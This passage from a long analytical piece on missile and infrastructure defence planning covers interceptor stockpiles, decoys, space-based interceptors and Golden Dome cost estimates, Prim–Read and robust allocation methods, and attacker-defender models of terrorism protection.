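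A defender who stocks only the average number of interceptors could run out. Against ten warheads, the plan with one look uses 19 interceptors on average, but it uses more if more than three warheads survive the first shot. To complete the plan in 95 attacks out of 100, the defender needs 25 interceptors, which is still well below 40.

The look also has to be accurate. Atkinson and Kress assume that a defender always knows whether an interceptor has hit. If the defender instead wrongly counts as destroyed one in 20 of the warheads that survive the first shot, the chance of stopping all ten drops from 92 per cent to just under 80 per cent, and the defence no longer meets the standard.

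For a national defence, the need for more sites may cancel the saving. A second shot takes time, so an interceptor site can protect only a smaller area if it waits to see whether the first shot hit. Wilkening reports that one site could cover the continental United States with barrage fire, but that shoot-look-shoot would typically need four to nine. An attacker could aim all ten warheads at the area covered by one site, so every site would need enough interceptors for the whole attack. Even at the average of 19 per site, the total would be 76 to 171 interceptors, compared with 40 for barrage fire. Wilkening concluded that shoot-look-shoot had no clear advantage for a thin national defence. The argument is weaker where a defender needs several sites anyway, or where the attacker will keep firing for weeks.

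### Decoys and concentrated attacks

A defender has to shoot at everything that might be a warhead. If an attacker adds two convincing decoys for each of ten warheads, the defender sees 30 targets. Firing four interceptors at each target takes 120 interceptors, three times as many as without decoys. The number of shots per target stays at four because only the ten real warheads can do damage. Wilkening chose two decoys because Britain apparently put two sophisticated ones with each warhead on its Polaris missiles to get past the defences around Moscow.

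Better sensors can reduce the number of decoys that pass as warheads, but the defender still has to decide how strict the test for a warhead should be. A stricter test rejects more decoys but also more warheads, which then arrive unopposed, while a more lenient test uses up interceptors on decoys. To set the test well, the defender needs to know how the opponent's warheads and decoys appear to radar and infrared sensors, and has to learn much of that by watching missile tests. Wilkening points out that US intelligence failed to monitor accurately North Korea's attempted satellite launch in August 1998.

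A defender needs more interceptors if the attacker can concentrate on one area and the defender cannot tell which. In the simplest case, a country with four defence sites needs enough interceptors at each to meet the whole attack. Limits on the attacker can reduce this requirement. In one of Wilkening's examples, Japan needs four sites against 100 North Korean missiles, and 400 interceptors would be enough if they could all reach every missile. If each site must be able to meet the whole attack alone, Japan needs 400 at each, or 1,600 in total. But if North Korea has only enough mobile launchers to fire ten missiles a day, three of the sites need just 40 interceptors each for a surprise attack, while the fourth might need 400. The total is then 520, provided that Japan can move replacements to the threatened site within a day.

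### Interceptors in orbit

A defender can avoid decoys by hitting a missile during its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when its engines are still burning and it has not yet released anything. The interceptor must be close to the launch point. The United States cannot easily station interceptors near launch sites deep inside a hostile country, so its planners have long considered putting them in orbit. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the current version of this idea to Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal from about 35 years earlier.

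Satellites in low orbit keep moving, and most are over the wrong part of the world when a missile takes off. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit to have one within reach of each North Korean missile. In the table, all the missiles in an attack launch within about three minutes.

| North Korean attack | Interceptors if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
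|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuelled ICBM | 400 | 500 |
| 4 liquid-fuelled ICBMs | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-fuelled ICBMs | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuelled ICBM | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuelled ICBMs | 16,000 | 36,000 |

A missile's fuel type determines how long its engines burn. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for about 170. Detecting and tracking the launch uses some of that time, leaving an interceptor about 220 seconds to reach the first and 120 to reach the second. With less time, an interceptor can't fly as far, and the area it covers shrinks faster than its reach.

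A switch from liquid to solid fuel could therefore leave a planned defence too small. A constellation of 4,000 interceptors, bought to counter ten liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15s, could counter only two solid-fuelled Hwasong-18s launched together. North Korea has already tested and deployed the Hwasong-18, and the study estimates that a constellation would take a decade or more to build and about as long to expand substantially.

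Launch timing, which the attacker chooses, matters almost as much. New satellites move into position about every 200 seconds, so if the defender could be sure of longer gaps between launches, a constellation sized for one missile could handle ten. Without that certainty, the constellation has to be ten times larger.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every interceptor works, that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and that the system does not try to protect Alaska or cities in the northern continental United States. If the kill probability were 0.7 and the defender wanted an 80 per cent chance of stopping all ten missiles, Wilkening's formula would give four interceptors within reach of each missile, which would make the constellation about four times as large.

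Costs favour the attacker too. The American Physical Society puts the initial cost of 5,500 interceptors at $100 billion to $180 billion. North Korea could add one more missile to an attack for perhaps $20 million, and the United States would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much to match it. This estimate relies on cost data from before launch prices fell sharply, so the ratio may be too high, but even a tenth of it would heavily favour the attacker.

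### The size and cost of Golden Dome

Golden Dome would include interceptors in orbit, but the Pentagon has not published how many it wants or how large an attack they should stop. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) therefore uses the office's own design for a system that would do broadly what President Trump's order of January 2025 asked for. It estimates that this system would cost about $1.2 trillion to develop, build and run for 20 years.

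Long extracts in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* show how the office reached that figure. Its system has 7,800 interceptors in orbit to engage ten ICBMs at once. If each missile needed two shots, 20 interceptors would have to be within reach, or about one in 390. To be close enough, they must orbit so low that the thin upper atmosphere drags them down within about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would therefore take roughly 30,000 interceptors. This layer would cost $743 billion, more than 60 per cent of the total.

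Cheaper rockets would not reduce the layer's cost much. The office already assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, lower than typical prices today, and at that price launches account for less than 5 per cent of the total. Most of the money goes on the satellites, at $22 million each.

Two shots per missile is also modest. If each interceptor had a kill probability of 0.7, the chance of stopping all ten missiles would be 39 per cent. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would require a kill probability of about 0.85, the top of the range that designers of ground-based interceptors hoped for in the 1990s. Golden Dome would have further layers to intercept missiles that the satellites missed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*, the budget office's version has 180 long-range interceptors at three ground sites and shorter-range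 ones elsewhere.

The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* counts 44 long-range interceptors in the existing defence. At four interceptors per warhead, they could engage eleven warheads if there were no decoys, and the 180 interceptors could engage 45. Neither number would be enough on its own to meet the 80 per cent standard against the 50 North Korean ICBMs that the Defense Intelligence Agency forecasts for 2035. That would require 250 interceptors even if each missile carried only one warhead.

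General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at about $185 billion and told critics that the budget office "is not estimating what I'm building". The two estimates may describe different systems. In El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, Guetlein describes a first stage, due by 2028, that would use mostly existing equipment to deter a limited attack by a rogue nation or a strike aimed at killing American leaders. That is a much smaller task than the one in Trump's order, which covered attacks by Russia and China. Without the space-based interceptors, the budget office's system would cost $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), but it would no longer meet the order's requirements.

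Even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. It has 7,800 satellites, or 780 for each missile launched at the same time. If that ratio held, 100 missiles leaving one region together would require 78,000 satellites. The ratio would be lower for launches spread around the world, because satellites out of reach of one launch area would be over another. An attacker could keep the ratio high by concentrating its launches.

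General Guetlein has raised a similar doubt. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* quotes him asking whether industry can build enough satellites fast enough to deal with the threat. Funding is also uncertain. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* reported in October 2026 that most of the funds requested for fiscal 2027 depended on a disputed budget bill.

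### Running out of interceptors

The formula gives the stock needed for one attack, but in a war the attacker can fire again the next day, and factories may take years to replace what the defender has used. The Congressional Budget Office, quoted in Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026), warns that Golden Dome's timetable depends on whether industry can make enough interceptors and radars, especially types "consumed in large numbers or destroyed in the Iran war". New defences at home will compete for factory output with replacements for stocks used abroad.

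Atkinson and Kress record that Iran fired 200 ballistic and hypersonic missiles at Israel in October 2024. With a kill probability of 0.9, a defender who wanted an 80 per cent chance of stopping all 200 would need three shots at each, or 600 interceptors. They price an interceptor at $2 million to $10 million, so 600 would cost between $1.2 billion and $6 billion. Two shots at each missile would take 400 interceptors and let through two missiles on average. A government can accept that number of hits from conventional warheads, which is one reason a defence that performs well in the Middle East may still be inadequate against nuclear weapons.

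Atkinson and Kress show that when an attack is certain to exhaust the stock of interceptors, the defender destroys the most missiles by never firing more than one interceptor at a time. With 100 interceptors and a kill probability of 0.7, this stops 70 missiles on average. Firing four at each missile stops about 25, because the interceptors run out after 25 targets. Yet a commander who saves interceptors for later attacks that never come may have let missiles through needlessly. The choice depends on how many missiles the enemy has left, the kind of number analysts got wrong in the 1950s and 1960s.

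Jamming and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, which Atkinson and Kress treat as effectively unlimited, could ease the shortage. Guetlein told senators in April 2026 that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at much cheaper weapons cannot work over the long term. But El Cronista reports that directed-energy weapons are part of Golden Dome's second stage, due in 2035.

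## Defending against an attack of unknown size

Wilkening's formula requires an attack size, which is often the figure the planner knows least about. In the late 1950s R. C. Prim and W. T. Read, working at Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Pentagon, developed a method that limits the damage an attacker can expect from each weapon, without assuming a number of weapons. Karr (1981), in *Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons*, traces the idea to a classified 1958 paper in which Read argued that a defence should make some targets hard enough to destroy that the attacker cannot attack many.

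### A price for each target

Suppose a target is worth *V*, and *P*(*n*) is the chance that *n* weapons aimed at it destroy it. The planner chooses a limit, λ, and gives the target enough interceptors to keep *V* × *P*(*n*)/*n* at or below λ for every *n*. The expected damage from *n* weapons aimed at that target is then at most λ*n*. If every target meets the limit, the expected damage from an attack is at most λ times the total number of weapons. This holds even if the attacker knows the plan and divides its weapons in the most damaging way.

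In the simplest case, each interceptor stops one attacking weapon, and each weapon that gets past destroys its target. A target with *m* interceptors then survives *m* weapons and is destroyed by the next, so the damage per attacking weapon is never more than *V*/(*m* + 1). To keep this within λ, the planner divides *V* by λ, rounds up and subtracts one. *Integer Prim-Read Solutions to a Class of Target Defense Problems* (Burr, Falk and Karr, 1983) proves that this rule uses the fewest interceptors possible. The table applies it to three targets, assuming that an interceptor at one cannot protect another.

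| Value of target | Interceptors at λ = 1 | Weapons that destroy it | Interceptors at λ = 0.5 | Weapons that destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 17 | 31 | 34 |

At λ = 1, an attacker with 17 weapons still destroys everything. The 14 interceptors have only raised the number of weapons needed from 3 to 17. Karr calls the number of weapons that makes destruction certain the target's "price". A Prim–Read defence only sets these prices, so an attacker who has enough weapons and is willing to use them can still be certain of destroying a target.

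A planner who instead assumes an attack of ten weapons, and wants none to get through, puts ten interceptors at each target because all ten weapons might go to the same one. This fixed-size plan takes 30 interceptors, one fewer than the Prim–Read plan at λ = 0.5. If ten weapons come, the defender loses nothing under the fixed-size plan but can lose the target worth 5 under the Prim–Read plan. If eleven come, the defender can lose the target worth 10 under the fixed-size plan but still loses no more than 5 under the Prim–Read plan.

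The planner still has to choose λ. Burr and colleagues suggest dividing the total damage the defender would accept by the attacker's total stock of weapons. A planner who would accept a loss of 5 against a stock of 10 sets λ = 0.5. This again requires an estimate of the attacker's strength, but a mistake in it does limited harm. If the stock turns out to be 14, the loss is at most 7.

### Finding the cheapest plan when interceptors miss

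With imperfect interceptors, the planner must decide how many to fire at the first weapon to arrive at a target, how many at the second, and so on, without knowing how many will follow. Burr and colleagues proved that a simple procedure, called a greedy algorithm because it makes the cheapest choice at each step without looking ahead, finds the smallest plan in whole numbers. Since the limit on damage rises in proportion to the number of weapons, the planner can treat each target separately:

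1. Give the first weapon the fewest interceptors that keep its chance of destroying the target within λ/*V*.
2. Leave that number alone, and give the second weapon the fewest that keep the chance of destruction by two weapons within 2λ/*V*.
3. Continue until the limit reaches 1, and fire at no weapons after that.

In one of their examples, the defender is prepared to lose a target if eight warheads come, so λ/*V* is one-eighth. Each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.4. Four interceptors would leave the first warhead a 13.0 per cent chance of getting through, just over the limit of 12.5 per cent, so it gets five. The second warhead gets four, which keeps the chance of destruction by two warheads at 20 per cent, against a limit of 25 per cent. The full sequence is 5, 4, 3, 4, 3, 2, 2, or 23 interceptors. Swapping the third and fourth numbers lowers the chance that three warheads destroy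 the target from 37 to 30 per cent, without using more interceptors or changing the odds for any other number of warheads.

The proof shows that one extra shot at an early warhead cannot save two shots later on. Each extra interceptor fired at the same warhead adds less protection than the one before, and the early warheads already get about as many interceptors as the later ones, or more.

Burr and colleagues also apply the algorithm to American cities, using 1980 populations, a kill probability of 0.5 and a limit of 200,000 deaths per weapon. The defence needs 414 interceptors in 71 cities. Of these cities, 39 get one interceptor each, while New York gets 139, although an attacker could still destroy it with 36 weapons. Solving the problem in fractions and then rounding up every allocation would require 446 interceptors.

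When interceptors are poor, each weapon added to the price takes more interceptors than the last. Karr worked out plans for 30 American metropolitan regions, all but the smallest of them defended, using interceptors with a kill probability of 0.2. A total price of 200 weapons takes 1,361 interceptors, 390 takes 3,687, and 778 takes 9,558. This is because the defence must stop the first weapon at a high-priced target almost without fail. In the 778-weapon plan, New York has a price of 134, so the first weapon must have no more than one chance in 134 of getting through, which takes about 22 interceptors.

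### Putting odds on the attack size

A Prim–Read planner ignores how likely each attack size is. A *Bayesian* planner assigns a probability to each size and chooses the firing plan with the best overall chance of success. In an exercise from Washburn's *Notes on Firing Theory* (2000), the chances of zero, one, two and three attackers are 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent. The attackers arrive one at a time. The defender has four interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.5, and wants to destroy every attacker.

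The planner works backwards from the third attacker, which would be the last, so the defender should fire every remaining interceptor at it. When the second attacker arrives, the chance that a third will follow is 0.2/0.6, or one in three. The planner uses this chance to compare firing different numbers of interceptors at the second attacker, including none, for every number that might remain. It then does the same for the first attacker. The best plan is to fire two interceptors at each of the first two attackers, leaving none for the third.

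With the same four interceptors, the plan that minimises the greatest damage per weapon is to fire two, then one, then one. The table compares the plans' chances of success.

| Interceptors fired at each attacker | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers | Overall, at the stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 (Bayesian) | 75% | 56% | 0% | 55% |
| 2, 1, 1 (Prim–Read) | 75% | 38% | 19% | 51% |

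Of these two plans, the Bayesian one is better whenever two attackers are more likely than three. Officials who disagree about the exact odds may still agree about that, so the break-even analysis that Kahn and Mann recommended is useful here. But if three attackers come, the Bayesian plan is certain to fail.

The method is well founded when the probabilities have a physical basis. Washburn mentions an attack of known size in which some weapons malfunction or other defences destroy them first. Test data can help estimate both kinds of loss, but cannot resolve what Kahn and Mann called "real uncertainty", such as a rival's future building plans.

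### Keeping the allocation secret

Prim–Read planners assume that the attacker can find out how many interceptors protect each target. Washburn thinks the method is probably a mistake if the attacker cannot. Prim–Read treats identical targets identically, but the defender might do better to abandon half of them and defend the rest strongly. This strategy, called *preferential defence*, works only if the attacker does not know which targets the defender has favoured.

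Bracken, Falk and Tai (1986), in *Robustness of Preallocated Preferential Defense with Assumed Attack Size and Perfect Attacking*, study 1,000 identical targets with perfect weapons on both sides. If the defender has 6,000 interceptors and puts six at every target, an attacker with 7,000 weapons can send seven to each and destroy them all. Against 9,000 weapons, the best secret plan leaves a third of the targets undefended and divides the rest into 17 equal groups, with one interceptor at each target in the first group, two in the second, and so on up to 17. On average 35 per cent of the targets then survive, and the attacker cannot reduce that figure by dividing its weapons differently.

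However, the best mixture depends on the attack size. The next table shows the results for 3,000 interceptors when the attacker knows the mixture but not how many interceptors each target has. The last row shows a Prim–Read defence, which openly places three interceptors at every target.

| Share of targets surviving | 1,000 weapons | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the actual attack | 86% | 57% | 27% | 13% | 9% |
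| Plan for 3,000 or fewer | 86% | 57% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan for 6,000 | 50% | 41% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan for 9,000 | 33% | 29% | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| Robust plan for 1,000–12,000 | 56% | 37% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| Robust plan for 1,000–18,000 | 49% | 33% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| Prim–Read | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A planner who underestimates the attack spreads the interceptors too thinly. Under the plan for 3,000 weapons, no target has more than six interceptors, so 7,000 weapons destroy every target, whereas the right plan for an attack of that size would have saved 23 per cent. A planner who overestimates the attack leaves too many targets undefended. Under the plan for 6,000 weapons, half the targets have no protection, and an attacker with only 1,000 weapons can destroy 500 targets.

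These losses are smaller if the attacker does not know what the defender assumed. Bracken and colleagues also consider an attacker who uses the standard best attack for a force of its size. Against that attacker, the defender loses nothing by underestimating the attack's size but still loses by overestimating it. The defender therefore has reason to keep the planning assumption secret as well as the allocation.

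In *Robust preallocated preferential defense* (1985), Bracken, Brooks and Falk had already proposed a way to plan without assuming one attack size. For each size in a chosen range, they divide the share of targets a plan saves by the share the best plan for that size would save. They choose the plan whose lowest ratio is highest. This is close to the regret rule, but uses ratios instead of differences. With 3,000 interceptors, the chosen plan guarantees at least 65 per cent of the best achievable result against any attack of 1,000 to 12,000 weapons, and widening the range to 18,000 lowers the guarantee to 57 per cent. With 9,000 interceptors, the two guarantees rise to 96 and 82 per cent, so a strong defence gives up much less to be robust than a weak one. *Robust Preallocated Preferential Defense Model* extends the approach to targets that differ from one another.

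A robust plan is rarely the best plan for the attack that actually occurs. In the table, the plan for 9,000 weapons does better than either robust plan against attacks of both 6,000 and 12,000. A robust plan guards against a very bad result at either end of the range of attack sizes, but someone still has to decide where that range ends.

The defender must also keep the interceptors' locations secret. Suppose an attacker with 1,000 weapons learned where every interceptor was under the plan for 3,000. It could destroy about 460 targets instead of 143 by attacking the undefended targets first and then the lightly defended ones. If every target instead had three interceptors in full view, the same attacker could destroy 250. A planner who expects spies to succeed and the attack to be small may therefore prefer Prim–Read.

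### When the assumptions fail

The Prim–Read limit depends on the planner's estimate of the interceptors' kill probability. In the eight-warhead example, if the kill probability turns out to be 0.2 instead of 0.4, the first warhead has a 33 per cent chance of destroying the target, against an intended limit of 12.5 per cent, and two warheads have a 60 per cent chance. An attacker still needs eight warheads to make destruction certain, but few attackers would need to send that many.

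The limit on damage holds whatever the attacker is trying to achieve, but it measures damage by the defender's values for the targets, which may be wrong. If the target valued at 2 in the first example is really as important as the one valued at 10, two weapons can destroy it at λ = 1, for damage of 5 per weapon. Karr thinks values are fairly clear for population centres and less so for different kinds of industrial centre. He also points out that a Prim–Read deployment in effect reveals the targets' relative values to the attacker.

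Karr treats the arrival of weapons one at a time as essential to the model. He argues that an attacker would choose to send them this way because it hides the size of the attack for as long as possible. The argument is plausible for missiles but weaker for aircraft, which might all come at once to overwhelm the defence. A group that arrives together reveals its size, but it may be more than the radars and computers can handle, in which case extra interceptors do not make the attack any harder.

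The model also assumes that the attacker commits its weapons in advance and cannot redirect them when a target is destroyed. For a single target this matters little. Washburn considers an attacker who checks the result after each weapon, and looks for the defence plan that makes the attacker use the most weapons on average to destroy the target. If the defender has 11 interceptors with a kill probability of 0.5, and each weapon has a 0.8 chance of destroying an undefended target, the best plan is to fire 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 interceptors at successive weapons. The attacker then needs 4.27 weapons on average, compared with 1.25 without a defence. Under the Prim–Read plan for the same stock, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, it needs 4.14. With many targets the difference could be much larger, because the attacker can send the weapons it saves to other targets. Karr calls the lack of such reassignment a serious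 weakness for many uses of the model.

Even when all the assumptions hold, Prim–Read is not best for every purpose. Karr proved that no other plan with the same number of interceptors has a lower maximum damage per weapon than Prim–Read. But he also showed that another plan results in less damage if the attack is large enough to destroy all the defended targets and some but not all of the undefended ones. And if the planner knows that any attack will exceed some minimum size, a Prim–Read defence wastes interceptors on limiting damage from smaller attacks that will not happen.

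### The Nike-X debate

In the 1960s the US Army wanted to protect American cities with Nike-X, the successor to Nike-Zeus. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who worked for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, used Prim–Read to examine what such a defence could achieve. His study, *Damage Limiting* (1964), assumed a kill probability of 0.8. Each interceptor cost $1.25 million, and each defended area needed a radar and associated installations that cost $400 million, as much as 320 interceptors.

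Once the cost of radars was included, the best design depended on the size of the attack. In one design that protected 30 areas, radars accounted for $12.0 billion of the $16.9 billion total, and about 3,900 interceptors accounted for the rest. With the same budget, a planner who expected a larger attack should defend fewer areas and put more interceptors in each. Kent had to choose an attack size, and used a design for 400 missiles.

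The table gives his main results. In each row, the first $5.8 billion pays for fallout shelters, and the rest pays for defences against missiles and bombers.

| Total spending | Missiles needed to destroy half of industry | Industry surviving 400 missiles | Population surviving 400 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.8 billion | 210 | 37% | 52% |
| $15.1 billion | 300 | 45% | 58% |
| $23.2 billion | 410 | 50% | 62% |
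| $35.9 billion | 530 | 57% | 66% |

Without the shelters, only 30 per cent of the population would survive, so the first $5.8 billion saved more people than the next $30.1 billion. That $30.1 billion also meant the Soviet Union needed 320 more missiles to destroy half of American industry, at a cost to the defender of about $94 million per missile. If the Soviet Union could add a reliable missile for less than that, it could offset the defence for less than the defence had cost.

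According to Kent's memoir, RAND's *Thinking About America's Defense*, his study found that an attacker could overwhelm any investment in limiting damage by spending less on a larger attack, and this moved American policy towards making sure that its own forces could survive and retaliate. A memoir is likely to give its subject plenty of credit, but Burr and colleagues also describe the study as highly influential.

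Kent's figures depend on how the Soviet Union would choose its targets. He assumed it would attack undefended cities first, so much of Nike-X's effect was to move damage from large cities to smaller ones. If Soviet planners insisted on attacking the most valuable cities first, the $15.1 billion programme could save up to 35 per cent of industry in a small or moderate attack. Karr would object to the design itself. In his view, a defender who protects some targets so heavily that the attacker turns to undefended ones has wasted interceptors, because the defence is meant to make the attacker use up its weapons on the defended targets. A government that cared most about keeping its largest cities might disagree.

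Supporters of deployment had an argument that did not depend on cost per missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advises the Pentagon, feared that Soviet missile defences would leave Americans unsure that they could retaliate, while the Soviets remained sure that they could destroy undefended American cities. It argued that an American defence would create a "balance of uncertainty". Prim–Read does not directly address this argument, because it measures expected damage, not each side's confidence. But the task force's argument does not determine how large the defence should be.

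By late 1966 the decision was urgent. McNamara told President Johnson that the Soviet Union had begun to deploy a missile defence around Moscow, and that China had launched a nuclear missile. In 1967 the government replaced Nike-X with Sentinel, a much lighter system meant to defend against small attacks, such as the one it feared from China. Planners designing for small attacks could again assume an attack size.

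## Defending when the attacker's aims and strength are unknown

A Prim–Read defence limits damage whatever the attacker wants to destroy, so it does not use what the planner knows about the attacker's aims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many economists and engineers looked for ways to use such knowledge, however incomplete. They were mostly thinking of terrorists, who can choose among many targets but can usually attack only a few.

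Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, set out a model that much later work builds on. In it, a defender divides resources among several sites. The attacker sees the division and attacks the site whose value to the attacker, multiplied by the chance of success, is highest. The defender does not know how the attacker values the sites, and has only a probability distribution over the possible values. Bier (2005), in a report also called *Choosing What to Protect*, explains that the two sides' values can differ because terrorists also care about publicity and how hard an attack would be.

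### Two sites and one budget

Suppose two sites are worth 10 and 6 to the defender, and the attacker shares these values. An attack succeeds with probability 1 minus the units of defence at the site, so 0.3 units leave a chance of 0.7. The defender has a budget of 0.5 units and puts *x* at the first site. The expected loss is 10(1 − *x*) if the attacker goes there, and 6(1 − (0.5 − *x*)), or 3 + 6*x*, if it goes to the second. The attacker will choose the site with the larger expected loss, so the defender does best to make the two losses equal. This gives *x* = 0.4375, which leaves 0.0625 for the second site and an expected loss of 5.625 at either.

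With a budget of 0.3, the defender should leave the second site undefended. Even if the whole budget goes to the first site, an attack there has an expected loss of 7, compared with 6 at the second. The attacker still prefers the first, so money spent on the second would not reduce the expected loss. The second site is worth defending only when the budget exceeds 0.4.

Now suppose that with probability *q* the attacker has a grudge against the second site and will strike it regardless of the defences. If the defender moves a little of the 0.3 from the first site to the second, the loss from a calculating attacker rises by 10 for each unit moved, and the loss from an attacker with a grudge falls by 6. The move reduces the expected loss if 6*q* > 10(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.625. Above that point, the whole budget should go to the second site. The switch is abrupt only because every unit of defence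 in the example does the same amount of good. If the first units did the most good, the defender would shift the budget gradually.

### Protection that sends the attack elsewhere

Bier and colleagues showed that leaving a site undefended can be the best choice in their more general model too, even if an attack there is sure to succeed. This is most likely when the budget is tight and the sites differ widely in value. Bier used the result to criticise American counter-terrorism grants. Congress had guaranteed every state at least 0.75 per cent of the money in one large programme. A second programme, meant for the cities at highest risk, grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year.

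The defender can also make a site too secure. Suppose the attacker values the second site at 12 because of its symbolism, while the defender still values it at 6. If neither site is defended, the attacker strikes the second and the defender loses 6. Adding 0.2 units of free protection to the second site reduces its appeal to the attacker to 9.6, so the attacker switches to the first site and the defender loses 10. This can happen only if the two sides value the sites differently, because when they agree, the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, and extra protection can't increase that loss.

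This tendency to divert attacks is also why Bier and colleagues found that one central defender does better than separate owners. Suppose two identical sites are each worth 10, a unit of defence costs 6, and the attacker picks the less protected site. A central defender would have to protect both equally, and lowering the attack's chance of success by a tenth would cost 1.2 but save only 1, so it buys no defence. Separate owners of undefended sites, however, each expect to lose 5, and either could divert the attack to the other site by buying a hundredth of a unit for 0.06. Each therefore keeps buying more defence than the other until both sites are safer, but together they spend more than they save in avoided damage.

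The result holds only if owners ignore their neighbours' losses and protection diverts attacks. Where protection helps the neighbours, as when securing one computer stops a virus from spreading, separate owners tend to buy too little of it. A central government may not behave like a central defender. Bier points out that an agency responsible for aviation may ignore the risk it diverts to other kinds of transport, and that a member of Congress from a small state has no reason to admit that the state is an unlikely target.

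Large numbers of similar sites are harder still to protect. If a defender cannot tell which of a thousand sites the attacker prefers, protecting one still costs the full amount but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being useful. Bier concludes that a central defender who counts both spending and damage should leave such sites unprotected and concentrate on the few that stand out. Another option is to make attacks more expensive, for example with intelligence work that breaks up plots. This can raise or lower the value of protection. When attacking is cheap, a small rise in its cost makes protection more worthwhile, because the combination may deter the attacker. A further rise makes protection less necessary if attacking is already expensive.

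### Announcing the defences or hiding them

Bier and colleagues found that the defender should make its allocation public. A defender who does so can still choose the allocation it would have chosen in secret, and may also be able to steer the attacker towards a less valuable site.

Suppose the attacker values the two sites at 10 and 9, while the defender values them at 10 and 6 and has a budget of 0.3. If the defender announces that it will spend 0.195 on the first site and 0.105 on the second, the attacker slightly prefers the second, and the defender expects to lose 5.37. If the allocation is secret, the attacker chooses at random, because the defender would put the whole budget on any site the attacker always chose. The attacker goes to the first site three times in eight, and the defender expects to lose about 6.38.

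Steering works badly if the defender has misjudged the attacker. If the attacker values the second site at 8.9 instead of 9, it attacks the first, and the expected loss rises from 5.37 to 8.05. A margin for error adds little to the expected loss in this case. Announcing 0.25 and 0.05 raises it from 5.37 to 5.7 if the original guess was right, and still steers any attacker that values the second site at more than about 7.9.

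Larger misjudgements can remove the advantage of publishing. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, found that publishing has a considerable advantage only when the two sides value the targets fairly similarly. If the terrorist values targets much more than the government believes, a government that publishes its defences may spend too much on the high-value ones. If the terrorist values them much less, the government may suffer for having left the low-value ones undefended. In their model, a government that keeps its defences secret defends every target, which makes it less vulnerable to both mistakes. The earlier result is consistent with this because it concerns the loss a defender expects given its own beliefs, but that also makes it a weak guide for a government that has little idea what its enemy wants.

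The case for publishing also assumes that the defender can divide its resources as finely as it likes, and that each addition to a site's defences does less good than the last. Air marshals violate the first assumption, because a marshal can be on only one flight at a time. Suppose one marshal can protect either of two flights, each worth 10, and would certainly stop an attack. If the attacker knows which flight the marshal is on, it attacks the other and the defender loses 10. If the defender chooses the flight by tossing a coin and keeps the result secret, the expected loss is 5. Preferential defence against missiles also relies on secrecy, because the last interceptor needed to stop an attack on a target can do more good than all those before it.

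Bier describes other cases in which a defender might want secrecy or deception. An attacker who does not know which sites matter may work it out from where the guards are. Computer security staff exploit this ignorance by setting up "honey pots", worthless machines that look valuable to a hacker. Some hackers prefer well-defended systems for the challenge, so advertising the defences attracts them. A government that has spent its money defending the wrong sites also has good reason to keep that secret. Attackers can deceive too. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) mention earlier studies that cite the Normandy invasion, in which the Allies devoted resources to targets they did not intend to attack.

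### Attackers who can try harder

In the model of Bier and colleagues, an attack's chance of success depends only on the defences. In Zhuang and Bier's *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2007), it also depends on the attacker's effort, which the attacker chooses after seeing the defences. In one of their examples, an attacker who makes effort *a* against *d* units of defence does damage with probability *a*/(10(*a* + *d* + 1)). The table applies this formula to an attacker for whom success is worth 90 and each unit of effort costs 1.

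| Units of defence | Attacker's best effort | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.7% |
| 1.25 | 2.25 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 3.3% |
| 8 | 0 | 0% |

The first units of defence make the attacker try harder to make up for the lower chance of success. Further units make the attack less worthwhile, and eight units deter it completely. The extra effort offsets only a small part of the defence's benefit, and the chance of damage falls with each added unit. An attacker who values success at 40 or less never tries harder in response.

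Zhuang and Bier assume that each side knows the other's costs and values. A defender who lacks that knowledge cannot tell how much defence will deter an attack. If success is really worth 160 to the attacker, eight units of defence are not enough to deter it, and the attacker makes an effort of 3 and has a 2.5 per cent chance of doing damage. The mistake is tolerable here, but a government that had promised complete deterrence would have failed to provide it.

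In *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, Hausken (2014) treats both the attacker's resources and how much it values each asset as unknown. In the main example, two assets are worth 10 each to the defender, and the attacker's resources are equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. As that maximum rises, the defender should at first spend more on each asset. Spending peaks when the maximum is 2.34 and then declines, because competing with a much richer attacker costs more than it saves. If the outcome depends very heavily on which side spends more, the defender should give up entirely once the maximum passes 5.35.

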